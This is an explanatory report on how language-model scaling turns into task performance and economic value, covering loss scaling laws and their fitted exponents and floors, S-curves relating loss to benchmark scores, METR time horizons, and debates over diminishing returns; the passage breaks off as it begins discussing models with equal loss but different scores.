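# From training loss to economic value: how language-model scaling turns into task performance and output

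## The question and the concepts needed to answer it

A language model is a computer program that predicts text. Given the beginning of a passage, it assigns a probability to every possible next piece of text. It can write an essay, a program or the answer to a question by choosing one piece after another. Much of the progress in these models since about 2020 has come from scaling, which means training larger models on more text with more computation. This has become much more expensive very quickly, and whether the results justify the cost matters to the firms that pay and to anyone who wants to know how far AI will change the economy.

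The philosopher Toby Ord put the sceptical view in Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* (2025). In a 2020 OpenAI chart, halving a model's prediction error took about a million times more computation. Ord concludes that adding resources hardly improves accuracy.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, drew a very different lesson in *Three Observations*, a February 2025 blog post. He wrote that a model's intelligence roughly equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it, so each tenfold increase in resources adds about the same amount of intelligence. He described the social and economic value of these steady gains as "super-exponential in nature", and therefore saw no reason for exponentially growing investment to stop soon.

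The two positions are closer than they sound. Both hold that a model's technical quality rises slowly with resources, and Ord allows that financial returns may climb much faster than technical measures. The open question is how much a small technical improvement is worth when people use the model for work.

### Loss, compute and scores

A *token* is the unit of text that a language model reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word or punctuation mark. During training, the model assigns a probability to each possible next token at every position in a very large body of text. The training program adjusts the model's parameters (its internal numbers) to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The *training loss* is the negative logarithm of that token's probability, averaged over all positions, so a lower loss means better predictions. With natural logarithms, the loss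 is measured in nats; a probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69 nats at that position, and a probability of one tenth gives 2.30.

No model can reach zero loss on real text, because people's writing is not fully predictable; many tokens can follow "My name is", for example. The loss therefore has a floor, and the part above it is the *reducible loss*. Two losses are comparable only if they are measured on the same text, split into the same tokens, with the same logarithm base. *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* (Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson, 2025) lists losses of 5.16 for OpenAI's GPT-2 (2019) and 4.36 for its GPT-3 (2020), but the paper's formula has a floor of 1.7 and gives a loss of about 1.95 for a model trained with as much computation as GPT-3. The listed losses and the formula's are on different scales, so subtracting one from the other would be meaningless.

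*Training compute* is the number of arithmetic operations, or FLOP, used to train a model. According to Ord's figures for Forethought, GPT-2 took about 4 × 10^21 FLOP, GPT-3 about 3 × 10^23 and GPT-4 about 2 × 10^25, each roughly 70 times the one before. Better algorithms let developers reach the same loss with fewer operations. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by this gain in efficiency, which makes models from different years comparable.

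The link between compute and loss is usually a *power law*: multiply one quantity by a given factor, and the other changes by some fixed factor, wherever on the curve you start. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book-length theory of deep learning, defines the basic *scaling law* as

L(C) = L∞ + A · C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is compute (or model size, or the amount of data), L∞ is the floor, and A and α are constants that researchers fit to the losses of models already trained. Only the part of the loss above the floor follows the power law. The exponent α is small for language models, so multiplying compute by a large factor reduces the loss only modestly. The book treats the law as a local description of data rather than a theorem, since different training set-ups give different slopes.

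Loss measures how well a model predicts text like its training data, but people mostly want models for *downstream tasks*, such as fixing a program or summarising a contract. Researchers measure performance on these tasks with *benchmarks*, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. One widely used benchmark is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering dozens of academic subjects.

### How the axes change the shape of a curve

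Arguments about scaling often depend on whether a curve is *concave*, so that each further equal step gains less than the one before (diminishing returns), or *convex*, so that each further equal step gains more. Equal steps add the same amount on a linear axis but multiply by the same factor on a logarithmic one, so changing the axis can change the curve's shape. The invented series below, in which a score is the square root of compute, is concave, convex or straight depending on which axes are logarithmic.

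| Compute | Score | Gain per added unit of compute | Gain per hundredfold step | Ratio per hundredfold step |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | | | |
| 100 | 10 | 0.091 | 9 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 100 | 0.0091 | 90 | 10 |
| 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 0.00091 | 900 | 10 |
| **Axes** | | both linear | compute logarithmic, score linear | both logarithmic |
| **Shape on the chart** | | concave | convex | straight |

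The same data can look discouraging on linear axes and encouraging when the compute axis is logarithmic. *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (Ord, Forethought, 2025) gives an example. When OpenAI introduced its o1 model, it showed accuracy on competition mathematics rising in a nearly straight line against the logarithm of compute. On a linear axis, the same points would level off sharply. The familiar chart of Moore's law has the opposite effect. Its vertical axis is logarithmic, so exponential growth in the number of transistors on a chip looks like steady progress.

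Loss falls as models improve, so a loss curve with diminishing returns is convex even though the gains are concave. It is safer to use "convex" and "concave" to describe the improvement rather than the loss.

Changing the quantity on the vertical axis can alter the shape of a trend as much as changing the axis's scale. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, compares two popular measures of AI progress. An index built from many benchmarks rises in a nearly straight line over time, while the length of task that models can complete rises more and more steeply. Lewis argues that these are essentially the same trend plotted on different scales, because on the tasks used to measure length, each additional 6% or so in raw score corresponds to a doubling of task length. He also argues that neither is a true scale of capability, on which each additional unit would always mean the same improvement.

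### Three S-curves

A sigmoid, or S-curve, starts flat, steepens and then flattens again as it approaches a ceiling. The usual formula is the logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Writers on AI plot S-curves against three different quantities. The resulting curves are easy to confuse, so this report calls them the success curve, the score curve and the progress curve.

The *success curve* describes a single model on tasks of different lengths. METR, a group that evaluates AI systems, brought it into the debate with *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). METR timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and ran the models on the same tasks. It then fitted this formula to each model:

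p = σ(β · (log h − log t))

Here p is the probability of success and t is how long the task takes a human. The constant β sets how steeply success drops as tasks get longer. The term h is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time, which METR calls the model's *time horizon*. If β is 1, a model with a one-hour horizon succeeds on about 67% of half-hour tasks, 33% of two-hour tasks and 9% of ten-hour tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical review of the method, gives GPT-4 a horizon of four minutes on METR's current set of 228 tasks.

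The *score curve* plots many models' scores on one benchmark against loss or the logarithm of compute. Scores begin near the level of guessing, climb, and level off because nothing can score above 100%. Gundlach and colleagues fitted such a curve to MMLU scores, and it levels off at 80%. No model in their data had scored higher than that, so the ceiling may reflect the models sampled rather than a limit of the exam. The curve's shape also depends on the axis. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, derive a formula for accuracy that gives a very gradual S-curve when plotted against compute and a much more abrupt one against the logarithm of compute.

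The *progress curve* plots some measure of the best available models against calendar date. METR's original study found that time horizons had grown exponentially since 2019, doubling about every seven months. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a sigmoid to METR's horizons instead and put its inflection point, after which growth slows, at 6 June 2025. They meant to show that the exponential forecast was fragile, not to make a forecast of their own. The last model in their data came out in November 2025, and the horizons Lewis lists have kept rising, from 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 to 719 for its successor, Opus 4.6.

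Evidence for one of these curves is not evidence for another. If the horizons of seven models double with each release, from seven and a half minutes to eight hours, the formula above (again with β at 1) gives them scores of 11, 20, 33, 50, 67, 80 and 89% on a benchmark of only one-hour tasks. Each model's success curve is S-shaped, and so is the curve of scores across releases, which is steepest around the fourth model. But the progress curve, drawn with horizons, is a pure exponential with no inflection. Someone who saw only the scores would report that progress had begun to slow after the fourth release.

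METR's logistic formula would still fit each existing model as well as it does now if horizons stopped growing tomorrow. Trends over time are easy to confuse with trends in compute, partly because training compute has grown roughly exponentially, so a chart against the date looks much like a chart against the logarithm of compute. But changes over time also reflect better algorithms, new training methods and changes in firms' spending.

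### From compute to national output

To say what more training compute is worth, a forecaster has to pass through seven quantities.

| Quantity | Usual unit | What connects it to the quantity above |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Training compute | FLOP | |
| Training loss | nats per token | a scaling law fitted to earlier models |
| Task score | share of tasks solved | benchmark results for models of known loss |
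| Task length | hours of skilled human work, at 50% success | human timings on the same tasks |
| Productivity | work finished per hour | experiments with people who use the models |
| Revenue | dollars a year | prices, adoption and competition |
| National output | dollars a year | an economic model of how different kinds of work combine |

Researchers know far more about training loss than about economic value. *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity* (2025) observes that compute for language models rose about ten-thousandfold between GPT-2 and the leading models of 2025, and that loss fell predictably, but that economists still had little rigorous evidence on how lower loss affects professional output.

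Some people argue directly from compute to revenue without examining the steps between them. OpenAI has published a pair of graphs in which its compute and revenue both roughly triple each year, suggesting that compute drives revenue. In Tremlett and Ord's *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (2026), Ord replied that revenue may drive compute instead, since higher revenue lets a company afford more compute. He also doubted that ten times the compute in one of those years would have brought in ten times the revenue. The fact that both rise together cannot establish the direction or size of the effect, which is the main reason for examining each step separately.

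Errors build up with that method. Suppose each of the six links is uncertain by a factor of two. If the errors are independent, they partly cancel, and the final figure is uncertain by a factor of between five and six. If they are all in the same direction, it is off by a factor of 64. A concave link followed by a convex one can give a result that is either concave or convex, so diminishing returns in the loss do not by themselves imply diminishing returns in revenue. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about capability, saying that exponential growth in effective compute may produce anything from linear to exponential growth in what models can do.

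### The running example: 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^25

We can follow one comparison through every link in the chain. A developer trains a model with 10^26 FLOP instead of 10^25, which are about five times and about half of Ord's estimate for GPT-4, respectively. The algorithms, the kind of text, the further training after the initial run, and the computation the model may use while answering all stay the same.

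That last condition makes the example simpler than reality. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, find that improvements increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, though larger initial runs continue to help. Algorithms also improve. In Ord's figures for Forethought, training compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms contribute a further factor of three, so effective compute grows twelvefold. Genewein and colleagues settle on tenfold, and the growth rates in Gundlach and colleagues multiply to fourteenfold. At Ord's rates, a tenfold increase in training compute takes about 20 months, during which algorithms would add a factor of about six, so models that appear 20 months apart would differ about sixtyfold in effective compute. A forecaster who attributes the whole difference between those models to the tenfold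 increase in training compute will overestimate the effect of that increase.

Gundlach and colleagues use the fitted law L = 1.7 + 1070 · C^(−0.155), where L is the loss in nats per token and C is training compute in FLOP. Under this law, raising compute from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP lowers the loss from 1.843 to 1.800. The typical probability for the right token (the geometric mean) rises from 15.8% to 16.5%. The total loss falls by 2.3%, but the reducible loss, which is the part above the floor of 1.7, falls by 30%, from 0.143 to 0.100. The 30% figure is only as reliable as the estimates of the floor and the exponent.

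## Estimating how far the loss falls when compute grows

The fall from 1.843 to 1.800 nats in the running example comes from a formula with three fitted numbers. Its usual notation is

L(C) = E + K · C^(−κ)

E, K and κ are the L∞, A and α of the earlier formula, renamed because A and α mean something else below. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) identifies the floor E with the entropy, or average unpredictability, of natural text. The value of K depends on the unit of compute. Multiplying compute by ten multiplies the reducible loss by 10^(−κ).

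### Where the formula came from

Kaplan and colleagues at OpenAI published an influential version in 2020. It had no floor, so the whole loss was a power of compute, with an exponent of 0.057. In 2022 Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind trained more than 400 models of different sizes on different amounts of text, and fitted

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The second term is the loss from having too small a model, and the third is the loss from having too little text.

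Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so C ≈ 6ND, and on a fixed budget a larger model must be trained on fewer tokens. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (Lu, 2026) derives the compute law by replacing D with C/6N, finding the N that gives the lowest loss, and putting that N back into the loss formula. The best model size grows as C^(β/(α+β)) and the best number of tokens as C^(α/(α+β)). The model-size and data terms of the loss then both shrink as C^(−κ), where κ = αβ/(α+β). Hoffmann's team found α = 0.339 and β = 0.285, which makes κ 0.155, the exponent that Gundlach and colleagues use.

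The exponents 0.057 and 0.155 differ mostly because they were calculated differently. Pearce and Song (2024), in *Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws*, point out that Kaplan's team left out the embedding parameters, which turn tokens into vectors, and worked with small models, where embeddings make up much of the total. Pearce and Song generated artificial loss curves from Hoffmann's formula, counted parameters as Kaplan's team had, and dropped the floor. They got an exponent of 0.066, close to the lower of the two exponents. They advise researchers to count all parameters and include a floor.

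*Scaling Collapse Reveals Universal Dynamics in Compute-Optimally Trained Neural Networks* (2025) gives a recent example of the fitting. The researchers trained models of several sizes, with five random starting points, and found the lowest average loss that any size reached at each amount of compute. They used that frontier to determine how long to train each size. They then fitted the floor, which can't be observed directly, together with the scale and the exponent to the resulting losses.

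### The running example

Extended to other budgets, the fit of Gundlach and colleagues (E = 1.7, K = 1070, κ = 0.155) gives these losses in nats per token:

| Training compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Fall from the row above |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 0.204 | 1.904 | |
| 10^25 | 0.143 | 1.843 | 0.061 |
| 10^26 | 0.100 | 1.800 | 0.043 |
| 10^27 | 0.070 | 1.770 | 0.030 |

The 30% cut in reducible loss repeats at every tenfold step, but each step removes fewer nats than the one before.

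The fall of 0.043 nats is an average per token, so it adds up to 43 nats over a passage of 1,000 tokens. The larger model therefore typically gives the whole passage a probability about 4 × 10^18 times higher. Gundlach and colleagues ask how much human text an ideal observer, who sees the probabilities from both models, would need to tell which predicts better. For a 5% risk of error, the number of tokens needed is 2.65 divided by the difference in loss. That is 62 tokens for the running example, 43 for the step before it and 88 for the step after. Such an observer could tell the models apart from a short passage, but this does not directly show which tasks the larger one can do.

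### Ord's paradox and the reply that came before it

In the 2020 OpenAI chart behind Ord's "scaling paradox", the exponent for compute is 0.050, so halving the loss takes 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20, or about a million, times as much compute. In his essay for Forethought, Ord defines accuracy as one divided by the loss, so the compute required grows as the twentieth power of accuracy. Ord thinks better algorithms do not change this growth rate, because they lower the constant multiplier but not the exponent.

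The figure depends heavily on treating the whole loss as error that a better model could remove. If the loss has a floor of 1.7, no amount of compute will halve a loss of 1.843. Halving the *reducible* loss takes 2^(1/0.155), or about 88 times as much compute, a little more than the 70-fold increases from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Ord also concludes that Hoffmann's curve scales even worse than a power law, because it bends on logarithmic axes. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) gives a more ordinary explanation, which is that a power law added to a floor always bends on such axes. Ord is right that the total loss barely moves, but much of it comes from unpredictability in the text, and counting that as model error makes scaling look worse than it is.

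The best-known reply to this kind of argument predates the essay and came from the pseudonymous writer Gwern. In November 2024, the economist Scott Sumner suggested in Econlib's *the importance of diminishing returns* that language models were running into severe diminishing returns from more data. Gwern answered in the comments: "The returns have always diminished, right from the start." Developers had measured the power laws in detail and used them to design their models. A loss higher than the power law predicts would be bad news, and Gwern's short note *Scaling ‘Diminishing Returns’* proposes using "diminishing returns" only for that case.

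Gwern also separated several problems that people lumped together in rumours about disappointing new models. A training run might have broken down, the loss might have missed its forecast, the loss might have matched its forecast while benchmarks stalled, or benchmarks might have risen without users noticing any benefit. A model with only ten times GPT-4's compute should not look like a new generation, since compute had grown by much more between earlier generations.

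This answers the claim that something has gone wrong, but not the complaint about cost, since a fully planned expense can still be poor value. Ord attributes the investment to the ample room to increase spending and the very large prize at the end.

Much of the disagreement disappears if the scaling law, the yearly growth of pretraining compute and the practical value of each tenfold increase are treated separately, as Ord did in early 2026. Ord thought the law might well still hold, without even a kink, but that growth in pretraining compute for leading models had slowed from more than tenfold a year to less than threefold. Ord also thought the value of each tenfold increase had probably fallen, perhaps because developers had already used the best text, such as books. Ord's main evidence was that OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5, which used about ten times GPT-4's compute, soon after releasing it.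 That is weak evidence about the loss, because a firm may withdraw a model that predicts text very well if it costs too much to run.

### Do cheap models catch up?

Gundlach and colleagues turn diminishing returns into a forecast about competition. They compare a leading developer with one that never spends more than $1,000 on a training run (a "meek" model), which they take to buy about 10^20 FLOP at the start. Each year, hardware gives both developers 1.4 times more operations per dollar, and better algorithms make each operation worth 2.8 times more. Only the leader also spends more, by a factor of 3.57 a year. They start with the same loss, and after t years the gap is

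gap = K · C₀^(−κ) · [3.92^(−κt) − 13.99^(−κt)]

where C₀ is the starting compute, 3.92 is 1.4 × 2.8, and 13.99 also includes the growth in spending. The gap opens because the leader's loss falls faster. It closes again because the leader runs out of reducible loss to remove while the cheap model is still removing its own. Setting the derivative to zero gives the turning point:

t = ln(ln 13.99 / ln 3.92) / (κ · ln 3.57)

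With κ at 0.155, the gap is widest after 3.3 years, at 0.20 nats. The paper calls this the inflection time, although it is the gap's maximum. The gap shrinks to 0.09 nats by year ten and 0.01 by year twenty. By year ten, the leader is using more than 300,000 times as much compute as its rival. The timing is sensitive to the exponent, and Kaplan's value of 0.057 moves the peak to about year nine or ten.

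It also depends on measuring the lead in nats. The leader's reducible loss is 52% of the cheap model's at the peak and 14% by year ten, and this ratio keeps falling as long as the leader's spending grows. The leader therefore pulls further ahead every year if what matters is the share of avoidable errors a model still makes. Test scores also converge in the paper, but only because it converts loss into scores using an S-shaped curve with a ceiling.

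The evidence for the forecast is mixed. Among models that cost between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best score on a harder version of MMLU moved closer to the best score overall. But prices for using a model also fall for reasons unrelated to training compute. When Gundlach and colleagues used parameter count as a rough stand-in for training compute, the gap appeared to stay constant or even grow.

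They also concede that the argument assumes a fixed body of human text. Models can learn skills that are missing from that text through reinforcement learning, which rewards their own attempts at tasks, or by training on text that models generate. Even on ordinary text, a tiny difference in average loss can accompany a large difference in ability. For example, a model has to learn the rules of elementary arithmetic to predict the tokens that involve it, but those tokens are too few to change the average much. In a game or other contest, a small edge may also decide who wins.

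### Choosing the floor and the exponent

Leaving out the floor distorts the exponent. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* refitted losses from six models in Pythia, a family of openly available models of different sizes, and found that dropping the floor cut the exponent nearly in half and made the fit almost ten times worse.

Estimates of the floor can be very unstable. *Logarithmic-time Schedules for Scaling Language Models with Momentum* (2026) fits the same training results in two ways. A single power law gives a floor of 1.045. Adding a second power-law term fits the data better and lowers the floor to 0.106. For the standard training algorithm, going from 3.6 × 10^19 to 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP lowers the loss by 0.29 nats under the first formula, which is 16% of the reducible loss, and by 0.26 nats under the second, which is 10%. The fall is therefore much safer to report in nats than as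 a percentage, at least within the range of the data.

The floor depends on the models as well as the text. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* reports a floor of 2.80 for very shallow networks with a context of only 100 tokens. A larger network with a longer context could presumably get below 2.80.

The table compares the main candidates for the exponent. They differ mostly because the first two apply to the whole loss and the others to the reducible loss. The fourth comes from *Neural Scaling Universality* (Liu and Gore, 2026). The last comes from Epoch AI, a research group that refitted Hoffmann's data in 2024 to correct errors in the original fit.

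| Source of the exponent | κ | Applies to | Removed by ten times more compute | Compute needed to halve it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI chart, as Ord reads it | 0.050 | whole loss | 11% | 1,000,000 times |
| Kaplan's fit | 0.057 | whole loss | 12% | 190,000 times |
| Hoffmann's fit | 0.155 | reducible loss | 30% | 88 times |
| Liu and Gore | 0.167 | reducible loss | 32% | 64 times |
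| Epoch AI's refit | 0.178 | reducible loss | 34% | 49 times |

The exponent is only valid with the other constants from the same fit. Putting Epoch AI's exponent into the formula of Gundlach and colleagues, while keeping their K of 1070, gives a reducible loss of 0.038 at 10^25 FLOP instead of 0.143. With the full set of refitted constants, which Pearce and Song list, a tenfold increase in compute lowers the loss in the running example from 1.912 to 1.880, a fall of 0.032 nats, compared with 0.043 under the original fit. Although the two fits describe the same experiments, their losses at 10^25 FLOP differ by more than the fall either gives for the tenfold increase. Part of this difference comes from extrapolation. Hoffmann's best-known model, Chinchilla, had 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, or about 6 × 10^23 FLOP, and the running example starts at 17 times that compute.

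In a position paper, Liu and Gore hypothesize that the exponent is one sixth for all current language models because it follows from general features of how they learn. Different data and designs would then change only K. *On the origin of neural scaling laws* gives some reason to doubt this. With two-layer networks, the exponent for model size was about 0.98 on artificial text built from pairs of tokens and 0.35 on real language. But the artificial text was far less predictable than real language, and Liu and Gore's mechanism requires fairly predictable text.

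### Whether the developer is on the curve at all

The compute law applies to the best split between parameters and tokens, and developers often choose another. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, but *Agentic Large Language Models* notes that this ratio is best only for minimising training loss with a fixed amount of training compute. A smaller model is cheaper to run. With Epoch AI's constants, the best model for 10^25 FLOP has 312 billion parameters. A 70-billion-parameter model trained with the same compute would have a loss 0.014 nats higher. The best split would reach that same loss with less than half the compute.

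Researchers also disagree on how best to split compute between model size and data. *Skaling* (2026) raises the sum of Hoffmann's two reducible terms to a further power, so that model size and data interact. At the largest scales, its recommended ratio of tokens to parameters differs from Hoffmann's by a factor of 100.

The supply of text may also run short. With Hoffmann's original constants, compute-optimal training takes 11 trillion tokens at 10^25 FLOP and 39 trillion at 10^26. If the supply stopped at 11 trillion and the developer put all further compute into a larger model, the loss would be 0.008 nats above the compute-optimal curve at 10^26 FLOP and 0.022 above it at 10^27. However large the model, the loss would stay at least 0.079 nats above the floor.

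Gwern doubts that the supply of text is that fixed, since developers can license archives, pay people to write and use models to generate or filter text. Liu and Gore think that the number of steps limits training, so reusing a large and varied body of text may keep lowering the loss. Either would ease the limit on data, but a forecaster who uses the simple law assumes that data never runs short.

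Dividing each model's loss per token by its average number of characters or bytes per token makes losses on the same text comparable across tokenizers. Suppose one model's tokens average four characters and its loss is 1.8, while another's average five characters and its loss is 2.0. The second model has a higher loss per token but a lower loss per character (0.40 against 0.45), so it predicts the text better.

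### Effective compute

The multiplier that turns training compute into effective compute is very uncertain. In the version of its model with a floor, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) estimates that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.8 months, with a 95% interval of 4.2 to 18.7 months. Over the 20 months in which training compute grows tenfold at Ord's rates, algorithmic progress could therefore multiply effective compute by a further factor of 2 to 27. The loss would then fall from 1.843 to between about 1.76 and 1.79, compared with 1.80 from the extra training compute alone.

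A single multiplier may also be the wrong measure, because some improvements help more at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) expresses the gain from switching from Kaplan's split of parameters and data to Hoffmann's as a function of compute. For a simplified version, suppose that the two recipes agree at some small budget, that model size then grows as C^0.73 under Kaplan's and C^0.5 under Hoffmann's, and that the loss follows Liu and Gore's exponents. The switch is then equivalent to multiplying compute by 2.2 at a thousand times the starting budget, and by 18 at a million times. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) raises the same possibility for its own estimates, which assume that an algorithmic improvement helps equally at every scale. If that assumption is wrong, a multiplier measured on small models will understate or overstate the gain for large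 ones.

This multiplier should exclude cheaper chips, because they lower the price of an operation without changing its effect on the loss. Lu also excludes lower numerical precision, provided the model learns as well as it would at full precision.

### Compute that the loss does not measure

The scaling law doesn't cover the growing share of compute that developers now use for reinforcement learning after the initial training, or for letting models reason longer before they answer. If half of the 10^26 FLOP in the running example went to reinforcement learning, the initial training would lower the loss only to 1.811, which is three quarters of the expected fall. The model might still be much better at mathematics or programming than if all the compute had gone to training it to predict text.

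Gundlach and colleagues assume that compute used to run a model can replace training compute, so that doubling one and halving the other leaves performance unchanged. If so, longer reasoning has the same diminishing returns as training. But Lu notes that researchers have not agreed on a formula for either reinforcement learning or reasoning time. For a model that relies heavily on them, total compute is the wrong input to the scaling law, and the predicted loss will miss much of the benefit of the developer's spending.

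## Converting loss into a task score

In the running example, ten times more compute lowers the loss from 1.843 to 1.800 nats per token. Whether a user would notice depends on how this changes the model's performance on tasks. Researchers usually estimate that change by predicting the loss from compute and then the benchmark score from the loss.

Predicting a model's loss first and then converting it into a task score is more accurate than predicting the score directly. Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024) tried both methods on two large models in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*. The average error was more than 30 points when they predicted scores directly from model size and training data, but about 4 points when they predicted the loss first.

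### The two-step method

This method often uses the *task loss*, which covers only the correct answers to a benchmark's questions. In one question from HellaSwag, a benchmark about everyday situations, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath, and the model has to choose what happens next from four options. The task loss is the model's total loss on the text of the correct option, divided by that option's length. For the first step, Bhagia and colleagues fitted Hoffmann's formula to these losses, with separate constants for each benchmark.

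The second step uses the logistic function σ:

S(L) = g + (c − g) · σ(s · (m − L))

S is the score, L is the loss, and c is the ceiling on the score. The floor g is the score from guessing, which is 25% when every question has four options and close to zero when the model must write its own answer. The midpoint m is the loss at which the score is halfway between floor and ceiling, and the steepness s sets how fast the score rises as the loss falls past that point.

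Researchers choose the constants that minimise the squared differences between the curve and the scores of models they have already trained. Bhagia and colleagues used about 1,400 pairs of loss and score, nearly all from checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training). They discarded the first tenth of each training run and averaged neighbouring checkpoints, because individual checkpoints were noisy.

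Researchers developed the method around 2024. Owen (2024) fitted S-curves to scores on MMLU and on BBH, a set of hard reasoning tasks, but used compute rather than loss. *Capability Salience Vector* (Ge, Xing and colleagues, 2025) reports that the errors shrank as more models were included in the fit. Gadre and colleagues used loss instead. In *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks* (2024), they trained 104 models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and related the models' average error on a group of benchmarks to perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. They then predicted this average for two models from experiments that used a twentieth of the compute. They fitted a power law, which can match the start of an S-curve but never levels off as the loss falls.

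*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes how Meta used both steps to forecast the performance of its largest Llama 3 model, which took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP to train. Meta predicted the task loss from models trained with at most 10^22 FLOP, then fitted the S-curve to those models and the older Llama 2 models, which had used more compute. The forecast for ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, was only slightly too low. The Llama 2 models made the second step much easier because they provided data beyond the range of the small models.

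### Scores for the running example

For the running example, we use an S-curve with invented constants. The floor is 0, the ceiling is 100%, the midpoint is 1.82 nats and the steepness is 50 per nat. For simplicity, the curve uses the loss on general text rather than a task loss. The last two columns of the table show the same models on two other invented benchmarks, discussed below.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Loss | Score | Score if questions are similar in difficulty | Score if difficulty varies widely |
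| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10^24 | 1.904 | 1.5% | 0% | 23% |
| 10^25 | 1.843 | 24% | 0% | 54% |
| 10^26 | 1.800 | 73% | 100% | 75% |
| 10^27 | 1.770 | 92% | 100% | 90% |

The loss falls by less at each step, but the score rises by 23, then 49, then 19 points. Diminishing returns in the loss therefore produce increasing returns in the score at first and diminishing returns later.

The score gain from ten times more compute depends on the benchmark, so a forecaster has to specify which one. The 49-point gain from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP is so large only because the midpoint lies between the two losses. The same step would raise the score from 95% to 99% on an easier benchmark with a midpoint of 1.90, and from 1% to 8% on a harder one with a midpoint of 1.75. If the midpoint were 1.69, just below the loss floor of 1.7, no amount of compute would bring the score above 38%.

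### Why scores follow an S-curve

The curve flattens at both ends because the task score has a minimum and a maximum. Its steepness in between depends largely on the mix of questions.

Suppose a model answers a question correctly exactly when its loss is below a threshold specific to that question. The score is then the share of questions whose thresholds are above the model's loss. A typical benchmark has a few very easy questions, a few very hard ones and many in the middle, so as loss falls, the score rises slowly, then quickly, then slowly again. The running example fits this pattern if half of the questions have thresholds between 1.798 and 1.842 nats.

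In the table's fourth column, every question's level lies between 1.81 and 1.83. The 10^25 model fails every question and the 10^26 model passes every one, although its loss is only 0.043 nats lower. In the last column, the levels are spread evenly from 1.75 to 1.95, and the score rises by 31, 21 and then 15 points, in proportion to the falls in loss. The models are the same in all three columns, so a score can rise suddenly without a sudden change in the models. A strict scoring rule can also make a rise look sudden.

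The mix of questions also matters when a model gets several attempts at each one. A model that scores 50% on average might have an even chance on every question, or it might always solve half of them and never the rest. With ten attempts at each question, it would solve 99.9% of them in the first case and 50% in the second. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) proves that calculating success over several attempts from the average score gives an overestimate whenever difficulty varies. An S-curve fitted to average scores is therefore a poor basis for predicting success over repeated attempts.

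### How accurate the forecasts are

Bhagia and colleagues tested the method on a model with 7 billion parameters, trained on about 4 trillion tokens, and one with 13 billion, trained on about 5 trillion. They fitted the curves to 16 models with 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, which together took about 1% of the compute of the two large ones. The forecasts were within 2 points of the actual scores on four of the eight benchmarks, including MMLU and HellaSwag.

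On ARC-Challenge, the forecast for the 7-billion-parameter model was off by 17% of the actual score. Replacing the task loss with the loss on ordinary web text reduced this error to 1.4% but raised the error on HellaSwag from 1.4% to 4.5%. The best loss to use evidently differs between benchmarks, and a forecaster has to choose one before seeing the result.

*How Model Growth, Recursion, and Boundary Operators Influence Scaling Exponents* (2026) fits a separate S-curve to each of 17 tasks and combines the predicted scores. For a model trained with 1.2 × 10^21 FLOP, the predicted overall score is 0.384 and the actual score is 0.387. This match is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance, because the researchers calibrated the curves on measurements from the same comparison.

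Good results may also depend on the choice of benchmarks. Bhagia and colleagues left out two benchmarks because their losses and scores were too noisy. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) re-examined 46 tasks that Gadre's team had tested and found that only 18 (39%) improved smoothly and predictably as the loss fell. On the other 28, scores got worse, changed direction, jumped, showed no trend or were very noisy.

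Lourie, Hu and Cho counted a task as predictable if its scores lay close to a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss, so their 39% is not the success rate of S-curves. They classed tasks with a sudden, S-shaped rise as irregular, because such a rise is hard to extrapolate from its flat beginning. A forecaster with data from further up the curve might predict some of those tasks well. The models were also small by current standards, so some tasks may have been too hard for them.

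Details of the experiment can also change whether a task's scores appear to follow a trend with loss. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, scores changed direction in Gadre's experiments but followed a clean trend in another team's, which gave the models more answer options. On BoolQ, a test with yes-or-no questions, the trend was visible in Gadre's models, which covered a wider range of losses, but not in the other team's, because their losses were all too similar.

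### When models with the same loss score differently

The two-step method assumes that two models with the same loss will get the same score. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) criticises both this assumption and the fixed logistic shape as too rigid.

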